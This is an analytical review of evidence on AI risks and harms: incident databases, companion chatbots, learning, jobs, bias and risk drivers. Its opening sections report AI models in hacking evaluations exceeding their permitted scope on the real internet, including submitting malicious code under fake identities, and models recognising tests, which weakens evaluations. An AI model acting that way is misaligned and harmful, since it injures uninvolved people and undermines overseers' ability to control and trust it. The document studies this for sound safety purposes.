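A model might also cause harm that nobody asked for. The most detailed study of this is AISI's *Incident Report*, which describes an accident during one of its own routine hacking evaluations. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Some of the models being tested had been acting against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given them access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters, so they had not escaped from a closed environment.

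XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports on an evaluation of seven models over 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, AISI confirmed a total of 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond what the model was allowed to do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted means, then submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test and used false identities to press for its approval. The code was never accepted, and AISI found no actual harm.

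AISI's own setup contributed, because some exercises mistakenly prohibited the route to the intended solution. In seven of 10 runs with these faulty instructions, Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route anyway. A person given an impossible task might instead ask for help or give up. The errors make the runs unrepresentative of ordinary use, although users often give models faulty instructions too.

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved this way. AISI replayed the situation in a simulation and varied the details. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack, although when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. It attacked less often in runs where it recognised the harm early, but once it had begun an attack it almost never stopped. The simulation is more useful than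 a count of incidents because it tests an explanation for the attacks. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook the developer for part of the exercise, telling it that the target was real should have lowered the rate.

Newer Claude models attacked much less often in the replays. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. The newer models did say more often that they were being tested. Anthropic had a related problem when it recreated a separate Mythos 5 incident. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at what Anthropic called concerning rates, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might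 behave well if they believed the target was real, but the recreation can't establish that because the models correctly recognised it as a simulation.

Not every developer's models have improved, either. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this general kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The rate of such behaviour depends heavily on which runs one counts. Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in 21% of its runs at AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems after a misconfiguration connected a supposedly closed test to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model could have had internet access during a hacking test, and found three of the four cases, a rate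 of one in 47,000. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious, which makes the rate for all four one in 120 million.

These rates differ mainly because the agents had different opportunities to cause an incident. The largest collection includes many transcripts of work unrelated to hacking, while AISI's runs were all hacking exercises with an open connection. AISI also counted any action outside the permitted scope, while Anthropic counted only serious intrusions. The search can also miss incidents, as the first one did when it left out a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident. None of the three rates would be a sensible estimate for a company that lets an agent manage its software.

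### METR's review of Anthropic's case for low risk

Companies have to judge the overall risk from evidence like this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was unlikely. It argued that the company's models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misbehaviour was low, and that unknown severe misbehaviour was very unlikely to affect everything a model did. It also argued that Anthropic's monitoring and other protections would probably stop much of the remaining danger. It lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as developers make them larger.

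The evaluation group METR examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but for a different main reason, that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

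The review is expert judgement about a company's evidence, with no new experiments. METR based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its own conclusions. Even so, METR agreed that the risk is low while rejecting much of the argument for it. This gives readers a reason to expect that the conclusion will no longer hold once a more capable model arrives, because limited capability will no longer protect people.

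### How far each kind of evidence reaches

| Risk | Ability | Attempt | Success outside a test | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Strong evidence, from simulated networks | Models attack when told to; no count of human attackers | A few accidental break-ins | No estimate |
| Biological misuse | Large gains on written tasks, no clear gain in the laboratory | No data | No data | No estimate |
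| Political persuasion | Strong evidence, from conversations with real people | No count of campaigns that try it | Little or no shift in one eight-week trial | No data on votes |
| Models acting against instructions | Strong evidence, from the same hacking tests | Seen against real people and systems | Four break-ins disclosed by Anthropic | None found by AISI in its incident |

The table covers only the studies in this section, and police reports or company records may contain more evidence of attempts by criminals. "Attempt" also means something different in each row. For the first three risks, a person must decide to misuse a model, and experiments on models can't measure how many people will. In the last row, the model makes the attempt, so researchers can observe it directly in a laboratory. This may be why the last risk, though the least familiar of the four, has some of the best evidence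 about its later steps.

The persuasion experiments involved real people, some of whom changed their minds, so they are closer to real-world conditions than tests on a simulated network. But a changed opinion isn't necessarily a harm. It is one if the voter was deceived, for example, and the high rate of false claims in the most persuasive conversations suggests that some voters were.

### Why a high score doesn't give a rate of harm

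A test supplies only one of the numbers needed to estimate harm, as with the chatbot that gives voters a wrong deadline. Zero Energy measures the chance of success against one target without human defenders. Estimating harm also requires knowing how many people attempt an attack, how many of them get past the safeguards, and how much each successful attack harms the victim.

A model's chance of success depends on the target. Attackers choose their targets, and most would rather attack a neglected network than a carefully secured one, so a low score on a hard test can be falsely reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, never got through Zero Energy, but it succeeded 94% of the time in Irregular's simulated network attacks, and it was one of the two models that went beyond their limits on the real internet in AISI's July evaluation.

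The problem is more severe for biology, because there may be very few attempts and a single success could do extreme harm. Doubling a beginner's chance of completing a laboratory task could raise the risk enormously or not at all, depending on whether that task was what had been stopping people from succeeding.

### Why a low rate today doesn't rule out later harm

Some low measured rates come from samples too small to rule out much higher ones. The five other models in AISI's July evaluation were run 44 times in total, with no confirmed action outside their limits. If the runs were independent and the models shared one underlying rate, that rate could still be as high as about 7%, because 44 runs would then produce no violations about one time in 20. Even at a far lower rate, a company that ran such a model thousands of times a day would see many violations.

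Abilities also change faster than researchers can repeat their studies. AISI expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time they tried. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure makes the pace look somewhat faster than it was, because the model belongs to OpenAI's cheaper line and might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Still, only about seven months passed between the first success on AISI's small, weakly defended network and the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. If a laboratory trial of beginners takes a summer to run and months more to analyse, many users will have replaced the models it tested by the time the results are ready.

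Safeguards on closed models don't prevent misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open model with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities and no working safeguards could become available between about March and June 2027. The gap may widen, and defenders will have better models by then. But a low rate of misuse measured on a closed, monitored service in 2026 would not be a good guide to misuse once such an open model is available.

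METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined the danger from AI speeding up AI research, drawing on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives, while there is still time to respond.

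## What has been measured about harm to users and society?

Generative AI already harms people through faked voices, false legal citations and bad advice. The main public record of these harms is a collection of news reports, which show what kinds of harm occur but not how common they are. Researchers need experiments or studies that follow people over time to learn whether AI caused a harm. They have run some on companion chatbots, tutoring and work, but most lasted weeks or months, and some results conflict.

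### What 499 incident reports describe

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) reviewed two public databases of AI incidents for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* and kept the 499 in which they judged generative AI to be at fault. Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. For each incident they recorded the type of output, who was harmed, what the harm was, and which failures contributed to it.

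Failures of use contributed to 301 incidents, or 60%. In 198 of these, somebody used the system maliciously, such as to commit fraud or spread disinformation. Others involved people using AI where nobody expected or wanted it, such as students cheating, or professionals failing to check its work. Failures in developing or testing the system, such as a tendency to invent facts, contributed to 118 incidents. Failures of design, mostly in how companies collected training data, contributed to 112. One incident could fall into several groups.

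Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. For example, fraudsters impersonated company executives, and people made sexual images of others without their knowledge. When an incident hurt the user, the most common cause was an invented fact.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-technical measures, including public education and disclosure, deserve priority. The 60% is weaker support for this than it appears, because they coded for the failure closest to the harm, and the person who types a request is nearly always closer than the developer who released the tool. Where they could identify the software behind sexual deepfakes, it was built on an open-source model. A user caused the harm in those cases, but a technical safeguard or a different decision about release might have prevented it.

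The 499 incidents also include unconfirmed harms. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had suffered, the coders assumed someone had. In one case, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the coders assumed this was the wrong decision.

The finding about who gets hurt depends on which events are recorded in a database. Both databases define an incident as a single event, which covers a fake video of a woman but not a user gradually ceasing to see friends. Li and colleagues accept that slow harms such as addiction and isolation may fall largely on users. They also discuss an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, which found that most harm fell on the person using the system. They attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI. That may be right, but the earlier analysis used a language model to code the incidents, which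 could also explain some of the contrast.

### Why a count of incidents isn't a rate

The number of reported incidents is roughly the number of uses times the harms per use times the share of harms that are reported. If reports double, any of the three may have doubled. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these three factors for one type of harm, in which a chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it, when someone in the United States asks for support.

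The AI Incident Database, one of two databases Li and colleagues used, held two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 concerned individual people, and the others were safety tests or general reports. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the true numbers by combining figures OpenAI had published about ChatGPT with estimates of how many people use each chatbot.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
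| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, the number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds while the rate almost halved. The rate alone doesn't show that more people were getting bad responses, but anyone who saw only the database would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

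The estimates are rough. They assume that people use other chatbots the way they use ChatGPT and that those chatbots fail equally often. The failure rates come from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, where models probably fail more often than usual, so the totals may be too high. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, they found only a 59% probability that use had grown without the rate rising. They counted responses rather than injuries, and nobody knows how many of the four million conversations led someone to self-harm.

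Press coverage distorts the count further. California makes companies that test self-driving cars report every collision, which allows a rare check on press-based counts, although these cars aren't generative AI. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the press-based AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The two monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they moved together perfectly. Allowing for delays in reporting raised it only to 0.20.

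The comparison is imperfect because the database includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human supervising, and because a minor scrape counts as a collision but isn't news. Still, if the press record tracks car crashes this poorly, there is little reason to trust it for harm from chatbot conversations, which usually have no witnesses.

Some of the biases in incident databases are known. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies and organisations. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that sudden, alarming events crowd out slow ones such as growing dependence. Adult third parties or institutions reported all of these incidents, and none of the records includes a child's own account.

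Journalists can also mistake incident records for research. Abraham and colleagues say that the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. When Abraham and colleagues adjusted the deepfake count for media attention and for the spread of the tools, the turning point moved from 2023 to March 2022. But they measured the spread of the tools by the "stars" that programmers on the website GitHub give to software they like, and stars are a weak guide to how many fakes people make.

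### What people complain about on Reddit

Social media posts can capture harms that never become news. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. The model picked out 575,000 that described a harm or a serious worry involving AI. The researchers analysed only posts that open a discussion, not comments.

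Of the selected posts, 45% expressed frustration, often about routine faults. Invented facts and other errors were the subject of 16%, and psychological distress of 14%. A post could belong to several categories. More than 70% described harm to the person writing, whereas most incidents in the study by Li and colleagues harmed someone other than the user. People post about their own problems and reporters look for victims, so each source over-represents a different group and neither shows who suffers most from AI overall.

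The posts are most useful for noticing a new harm early. About 8,500 of them described grief after a company changed or withdrew an AI companion. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. The categories also separate problems that a general heading such as "bias" would hide, including delivery drivers' belief that an algorithm sets their pay unfairly.

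The percentages can't be used to estimate how common these harms are. The researchers chose the 1,000 Reddit communities with the highest proportion of posts about AI harm, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. To test the model that filtered the posts, Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. Fifteen of the accepted posts didn't belong, which suggests that about 30% of the 575,000 don't either. One of the rejected posts should have been accepted. The model rejected about five million posts, so that error rate would mean it missed roughly 100,000, but the true number could be far from that because the check was so small.

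### Companion chatbots and mental health

Many people, especially young people, now ask chatbots for help with personal problems. Brown University School of Public Health (2025) reported that more than one in ten American adolescents and young adults used chatbots for mental health advice, including about one in five of those aged 18 to 21. More than 93% of these users said the advice helped. These figures are good evidence of how many young people use chatbots this way, but users' opinions are weak evidence of benefit or harm, because someone can like advice that makes things worse.

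The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) makes two much larger claims that their sources do not support well. The first is that at least 24% of US adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship. The panel cites two studies, but neither sampled the general population. *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* (Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 499 adults who had a mental health condition and had already used a language model. *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion* (Callahan, Tanner and colleagues, 2026) studied members of Headspace, a paid wellbeing app, and most of the researchers worked for the company.

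The 24% matches a survey that the panel doesn't cite for it, *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*. The researchers warned that their sample probably overrepresented keen technology users. After adjusting for this, they conservatively estimated that 13 to 17 million US adults use language models for mental health, or about 5–6% of the adult population. The panel's "at least 24%" is about four times that share.

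The panel's second claim is that studies document harmful responses in 9% of interactions. This figure appears to come from Rousmaniere and colleagues, who found that 9% of people had *ever* received a harmful or inappropriate response. Someone with one bad reply in 200 conversations would count towards the 9%, so the rate per interaction is probably much lower. Most of the bad responses were also less alarming than the word "harmful" implies. Over half of the people affected said the response was factually wrong, and only four people in the survey said a model had encouraged harmful behaviour. But users may not recognise harmful advice, especially when it agrees with them.

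These surveys can't show whether chatbots make people better or worse off, because people who turn to a chatbot may already be lonelier than those who don't. Random assignment solves this problem. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

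The trial is good evidence against a large, rapid effect on the average person. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would usually miss a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which could matter a great deal across millions of users. Assigning people to chat every day also doesn't reproduce the experience of someone who seeks out a companion and talks to it for hours. The United Nations panel reports that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as human contact does. Both findings can hold if a conversation relieves loneliness for an evening without changing it over three weeks.

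The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented personalities, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to remain intensive users, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being.

Each increase of one standard deviation in the intensity of use at the start was linked, through continued use, to a small decrease in later well-being of about 0.03 standard deviations. Early use had no clear association with later well-being apart from this indirect link. The researchers measured continued use and final well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell whether the chatbot lowered people's well-being or people who felt worse turned to the chatbot. Almost two-thirds of the original participants didn't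 return, and they may have fared differently from those who did.

Zhang and colleagues say that less time with other people in person mainly explained the link, but their estimates support this only weakly. Time with other people accounted for about −0.02 of the association for each measure of use, while the remaining part was −0.05 or −0.06. The remaining part wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero, but that doesn't show it was zero. Their explanation is plausible, but others could account for most of the link.

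The trial and the survey therefore don't contradict each other. The association in the survey is too small to detect in a trial of 183 people, and a survey can't show that it is causal. Neither design is suited to studying rare disasters, such as a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. Lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to several deaths, but a trial would need an enormous number of participants to detect a change in such a rare outcome.

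### Learning

The United Nations panel describes a 2025 trial in Türkiye in which researchers randomly assigned nearly a thousand secondary school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with an AI tutor that gave hints and guided them step by step, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. On a later test, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI. The tutor reduced this harm.

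Judged by the practice scores alone, both tools would have looked like a great success. Those scores measured how well students performed with a chatbot's help, while the later test measured what they had learned. Researchers who measure only the quality of work done with AI can overestimate learning in the same way, as can teachers who mark homework.

The trial covered one subject in one country, so the effects may differ elsewhere or with younger children. It suggests that the effect of AI on learning depends heavily on how the tool is designed, so an average across all tools would do little to help a school decide whether to buy an AI tutor.

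Many students already use AI in ways that are probably closer to the ordinary chatbot than to the tutor. The panel cites a survey of European secondary schools in which 31% of students used AI to produce full solutions, and only about half of the schools regulated its use. These figures measure exposure, but don't show whether those students learned less, or by how much.

### Jobs and the economy

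Researchers can measure AI's effect on a single task, on employment in an occupation, or on a whole economy. The evidence is strongest for single tasks. The United Nations panel reports that AI improves productivity on well-defined tasks, and that AI-assisted screening of research literature may have cut the workload by about 60% in some settings.

A company can complete individual tasks faster without becoming more productive. In the Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues collected, some employees complain about having to sort through coworkers' unhelpful AI output. An experiment that times only the person producing a document would record the time saved but miss the time someone else spent correcting it. Faster work doesn't determine what happens to jobs either. A company that can answer customers twice as fast could dismiss half its staff or answer twice as many customers.

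The two main studies of employment that the panel cites reached different results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a relative decline in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found effects close to zero on hours, wages and hiring in Denmark.

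Both could be right. If companies respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, the effect would appear first among young workers, and an average over all workers could hide it. Danish employers may also have reacted differently from American ones. Young workers may find jobs in other occupations, so a relative decline doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs in total. Occupations exposed to AI may also have shrunk for other reasons, such as a downturn in the technology industry, which a comparison between occupations can't fully rule out.

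Companies' announcements about AI are unreliable. The panel warns of "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate what they do with AI, and considers the problem particularly acute when companies blame layoffs on AI. An executive may prefer crediting new technology to admitting that sales are falling. A tally of such announcements would have the same weakness as a tally of incidents, because both include only what people chose to report.

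Most of the panel's numbers for the whole economy are forecasts. Cautious estimates have AI raising productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years, while intermediate ones have it raising output by 5–7%. In one scenario where AI automates all work, output grows tenfold and wages fall sharply. The panel also cites a survey of economists and other forecasters, with a median forecast of about 1.2% a year by 2030. The panel's main text describes this figure as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but a footnote describes it as total productivity growth, so it may not be an estimate of what AI adds.

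Weak effects so far don't rule out large ones later. Companies often have to retrain staff and reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology, so measured productivity can stall or fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the optimistic forecasts hard to test, because a disappointing result this year fits them as well as a good one. The evidence comes mainly from large companies and formal jobs in rich countries, so it may not apply to most of the world's workers.

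### Bias and unequal performance across languages

Tests have shown that AI models work much better in some languages than in others. The United Nations panel describes a test of machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. "Smallpox" became "syphilis", and a sentence telling a patient that they had received intravenous antibiotics became one about intravenous insecticides. The panel also reports that the performance gap between widely used and neglected languages isn't narrowing.

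A test like this shows that the system makes a dangerous error and can measure how often it does so on a fixed set of sentences. As with the wrong voting deadline, the harm also depends on how many people rely on the answer and how many notice the mistake. If a translation turns antibiotics into insecticides, everyone may notice the error because it is absurd. A wrong dose would look less strange, so it could do more damage, but a test might count the two errors equally.

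Evidence about outcomes is also uneven across languages. The panel reports that an AI tool giving clinical support in English improved outcomes in Kenya. It also reports that health workers in Rwanda responded positively to a similar tool that translates to and from Kinyarwanda. The Rwandan tool may work just as well, but the workers' approval doesn't show that patients recovered faster. If researchers mostly study outcomes in English, they will know least about the consequences in the languages where models make the most errors.

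The same distinction applies to bias. Suppose a company uses a language model to rank job applicants. Researchers can submit identical CVs under different names, and if the scores differ, the model treats the names differently, but the test doesn't measure how many applicants missed out on a job as a result. A recruiter might ignore the ranking, or might follow it more closely for some applicants than for others, which would make hiring more unequal than the test suggests. To measure the effect on hiring, researchers would need data on who applied, who was interviewed and who was hired, and a comparison with hiring before the company used the model.

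Outcome data without such a comparison also have limits. The panel cites at least 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on facial recognition, which isn't generative AI. In nearly all of them, the person arrested was Black. These are severe harms, and no test score could have established that they happened. But the cases don't show how many searches the police ran or how many wrongful arrests never became public, so researchers can't use them to calculate an error rate. Researchers could measure one by testing the software on a balanced set of photographs, which would also help to show whether the software or the way police used it was responsible.

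### How long the studies lasted

Many of the feared harms would take years to develop, and few of the studies lasted more than a year. The last column of the table below is a rough judgement based on how each harm would come about.

| Feared harm | How long the evidence runs | When the harm might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a companion, or loss of human relationships | 21 days in the trial, about a year in the survey | Months to many years |
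| Weaker skills because AI does the work | Practice followed by a later test in the Türkiye trial | By the next test, or over a whole education |
| Fewer jobs or lower wages | Less than three years from ChatGPT's release to the two 2025 studies | Years to decades |
| Harm from a mistranslation or biased decision | Usually a single round of tests | Immediately, or over a career |

Short studies are adequate for some of these questions. The trial in Türkiye found a loss of learning as soon as students took a test without AI, and a patient who gets the wrong medicine may suffer within hours. Short studies are least adequate for AI companions. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), another study that followed people over time, had participants talk to a chatbot once a week for a month. Few human friendships form or end that quickly, and cumulative effects on society as a whole would take even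 longer to appear.

Longer studies can be harder to interpret because companies change their products during the research. Zhang and colleagues collected their data between September 2024 and May 2026. During that time, Character.AI restricted users under 18 and began to phase out its older models, so some participants may have been answering questions about a noticeably different product in the second survey.

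The largest gap in the evidence is about children. A child who was ten when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 is now about fourteen, so no study could yet show how growing up with chatbots affects an adult's friendships, education or work.

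## Which drivers of risk have received little measurement?

Researchers have put far more work into testing how often AI models fail than into studying how many people encounter the failures, who gets hurt, and why companies release systems that fail. All of these affect the total harm, and some of the least-studied drivers could change it by a factor of a hundred.

### From a failure rate to a number of people harmed

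For many risks, the expected harm is the product of four numbers: the number of exposures, the failures per exposure, the chance that a failure causes harm, and the size of the harm. An exposure is one occasion when someone relies on the system, such as asking a chatbot one question.

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000,000 questions about medicines and gets 1,000 of them (0.1%) wrong. Some people will check the answer with a pharmacist, and others will take the wrong dose. If the chance that a wrong answer harms someone is between 0.1% and 10%, the number of people harmed is between 1 and 100. The harm could range from an upset stomach to death.

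More testing of the model can't narrow that range, because the developer in this example already knows the failure rate exactly. The hundredfold uncertainty comes entirely from what people do with the answer. A study that followed users and put the chance of harm between 1% and 2% would narrow the estimate to between 10 and 20 people.

A better test score doesn't guarantee less harm. If a new model makes only 100 mistakes in a million answers, but people use it where nobody can check the answers and 10% of the mistakes cause harm, it harms 10 people. The older model makes more mistakes, but it might harm only one person if people check nearly all of its answers.

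Specialists in other kinds of risk often sort evidence into hazard (what could go wrong), exposure and vulnerability. Neither the AI Risk Repository nor the conference counts use this scheme, so they don't show how many studies measured each of the three.

### Competition between developers

A company that holds back a model for another month of testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If every company reasons this way, they may all test less than they would like. Bengio and colleagues describe similar pressure on governments, which may hesitate to slow their own developers if they think other countries won't follow. Competition could therefore raise the failure rate by shortening tests, and raise exposure by bringing releases forward. Companies also have less reason to pay for prevention because much of the harm from a failure falls on people who aren't customers, such as someone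 whose face appears in a fake sexual image.

The mechanism is plausible, but Bengio and colleagues don't estimate the size of its effect. The closest evidence they cite is a study of companies' earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies kept some kinds of commitment better than others. Competition could explain this, but so could staff shortages or vague wording. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks, so competition doesn't stop companies from making public safety commitments.

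Better evidence would come from records of how many days of testing companies planned for each model, how many they carried out, and whether they tested less when a rival announced a release. Researchers would then need to measure how many more failures reach users when a company cuts testing from, say, six weeks to three, because cutting the last weeks would do little damage if they rarely uncover anything.

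*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) also recommends research on competitive dynamics, along with team structure and whether staff feel able to raise problems. It suggests that these conditions may help explain why the same safety measure works in one organisation and fails in another.

### Products designed to hold attention

A company that earns more when people use its chatbot for longer has a reason to make the chatbot agreeable. Training can also make a chatbot agreeable without anyone intending it, because developers often train models on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A user who hears only agreement may come to depend on the chatbot or grow more confident in a false belief.

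According to OpenAI figures reported by Bengio and colleagues, about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and about 0.07% show signs consistent with psychosis or mania. Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users at 700 million in 2025, so these percentages represent about a million people and 490,000 people. The figures don't establish that ChatGPT caused the attachment or the illness, because some of these people would have been unwell anyway.

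An experiment cited in the same report tests the effect of design more directly. Researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so the usual tests missed the increase. But the researchers measured only the models' answers, not the effect on users, and a warm tone is only one of the features that might keep people talking.

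The most useful missing study would randomly assign people to two versions of the same product that differ in one feature, such as whether the chatbot sends messages inviting them back. It would track sleep, time with friends and the ability to stop using the product, as well as hours of use. The 21-day trial described earlier compared an AI companion with word games, so it couldn't show which features make a companion harmful.

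### The scale and setting of use

The number of users is one of the better-known facts about AI. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 200 million to 700 million in about a year, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the United Nations panel puts weekly users of all conversational AI at over a billion. National estimates are rougher. Those that Bengio and colleagues use come largely from computers running Microsoft Windows, adjusted for how many people own a computer or use a phone instead. By these estimates, more than half of working-age people use AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but fewer than 10% do in many poorer countries. The adjustments matter most where few people own computers, so the estimates are probably least reliable for poorer countries.

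User counts don't measure how often people are exposed to a particular risk. Someone who asks for a soup recipe and someone who asks whether to stop taking a heart drug each count as one user. The United Nations panel cites a finding that about one in four chatbot conversations concern health or wellness, but that category includes both stretching exercises and chest pain. To estimate harm, researchers need to know how many people ask questions where a wrong answer would be dangerous, and how many have no other source of advice.

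Studies of real use can find failures that benchmarks miss. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions, which found that models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. This gives a better estimate of how often models fail than an exam would, but it doesn't show how many patients were harmed.

Third-party products are harder to study. Many companies build services on another developer's model, and may add instructions, connect it to a database or let it send emails. Bengio and colleagues say that developers and regulators struggle to monitor all the products that depend on a given model. The developer of an open-weight model may see no usage, because other companies can run it on their own machines. The United Nations panel concludes that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings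 and users, rather than the model alone.

Regulators can't do that for products they don't know exist. A register of the models behind products in sensitive fields would be a basic improvement. It would record how much each model is used, which decisions it affects and how often a person checks its output. Medicine and lending would be sensible places to start, since mistakes there can do serious harm and organisations already keep records of their decisions.

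### Vulnerable groups and regions

Bengio and colleagues report studies suggesting that people with existing mental health difficulties use AI more heavily, and that chatbots may amplify delusions in people already prone to them. If both are true, exposure and vulnerability rise together, and an average over all users will understate the risk.

Suppose a tenth of a chatbot's users are vulnerable and have a 10% chance of harm from each failure, while the chance for everyone else is 0.1%. If everyone used the chatbot equally, 1,000 failures would harm about 11 people. If the vulnerable tenth accounted for half of all use, 1,000 failures would harm about 50. The developer would see the same failure rate in both cases, and a survey that counted users but not how much each used the chatbot would miss the difference.

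Most of the available evidence on regions is about languages. Bengio and colleagues cite findings that chatbots are more likely to produce harmful responses in languages that are rare in their training data. The United Nations panel estimates that more than 1,000 languages have the social and digital foundations needed for inclusion in AI systems but remain unserved. This evidence concerns how well the systems perform, which is part of the failure rate. A region's vulnerability depends on other things, such as whether a patient can reach a doctor for a second opinion and whether a fraud victim can get the money back.

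Bengio and colleagues call for more research on how the prevalence of risks varies between regions, especially in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Low adoption of AI currently limits exposure in many of these places, but adoption can rise much faster than the number of doctors. Researchers could measure vulnerability by giving people in several countries the same harmless error, recording who notices it and who acts on it, and then correcting it. Comparing the results by age, education and access to other advice would show whether country is the right way to group people.

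### Effects that build up over years

Some feared harms could occur even when an AI system works correctly. A student who gets correct answers from a chatbot may never learn to work them out, and a doctor who relies on an accurate tool may gradually lose the skill to work without it. The failure rate in these cases could be zero, so the simple calculation would give zero harm.

The evidence so far covers short periods. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. This is worrying because the clinicians are trained professionals doing important work. But a before-and-after comparison can't by itself rule out that other changes during those months caused the decline, and it doesn't show whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse with practice.

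A survey of 666 people found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a scale of critical thinking. This is weaker evidence because the participants assessed themselves, and because people who dislike demanding thought may choose to use AI more.

If a skill declined by 1% a year, it would be about 18% weaker after 20 years, but few one-year studies could distinguish a 1% decline from chance. Measuring such a slow decline would require researchers to test the same people regularly for many years, without AI help during the tests, and to compare them with similar people who use AI less.

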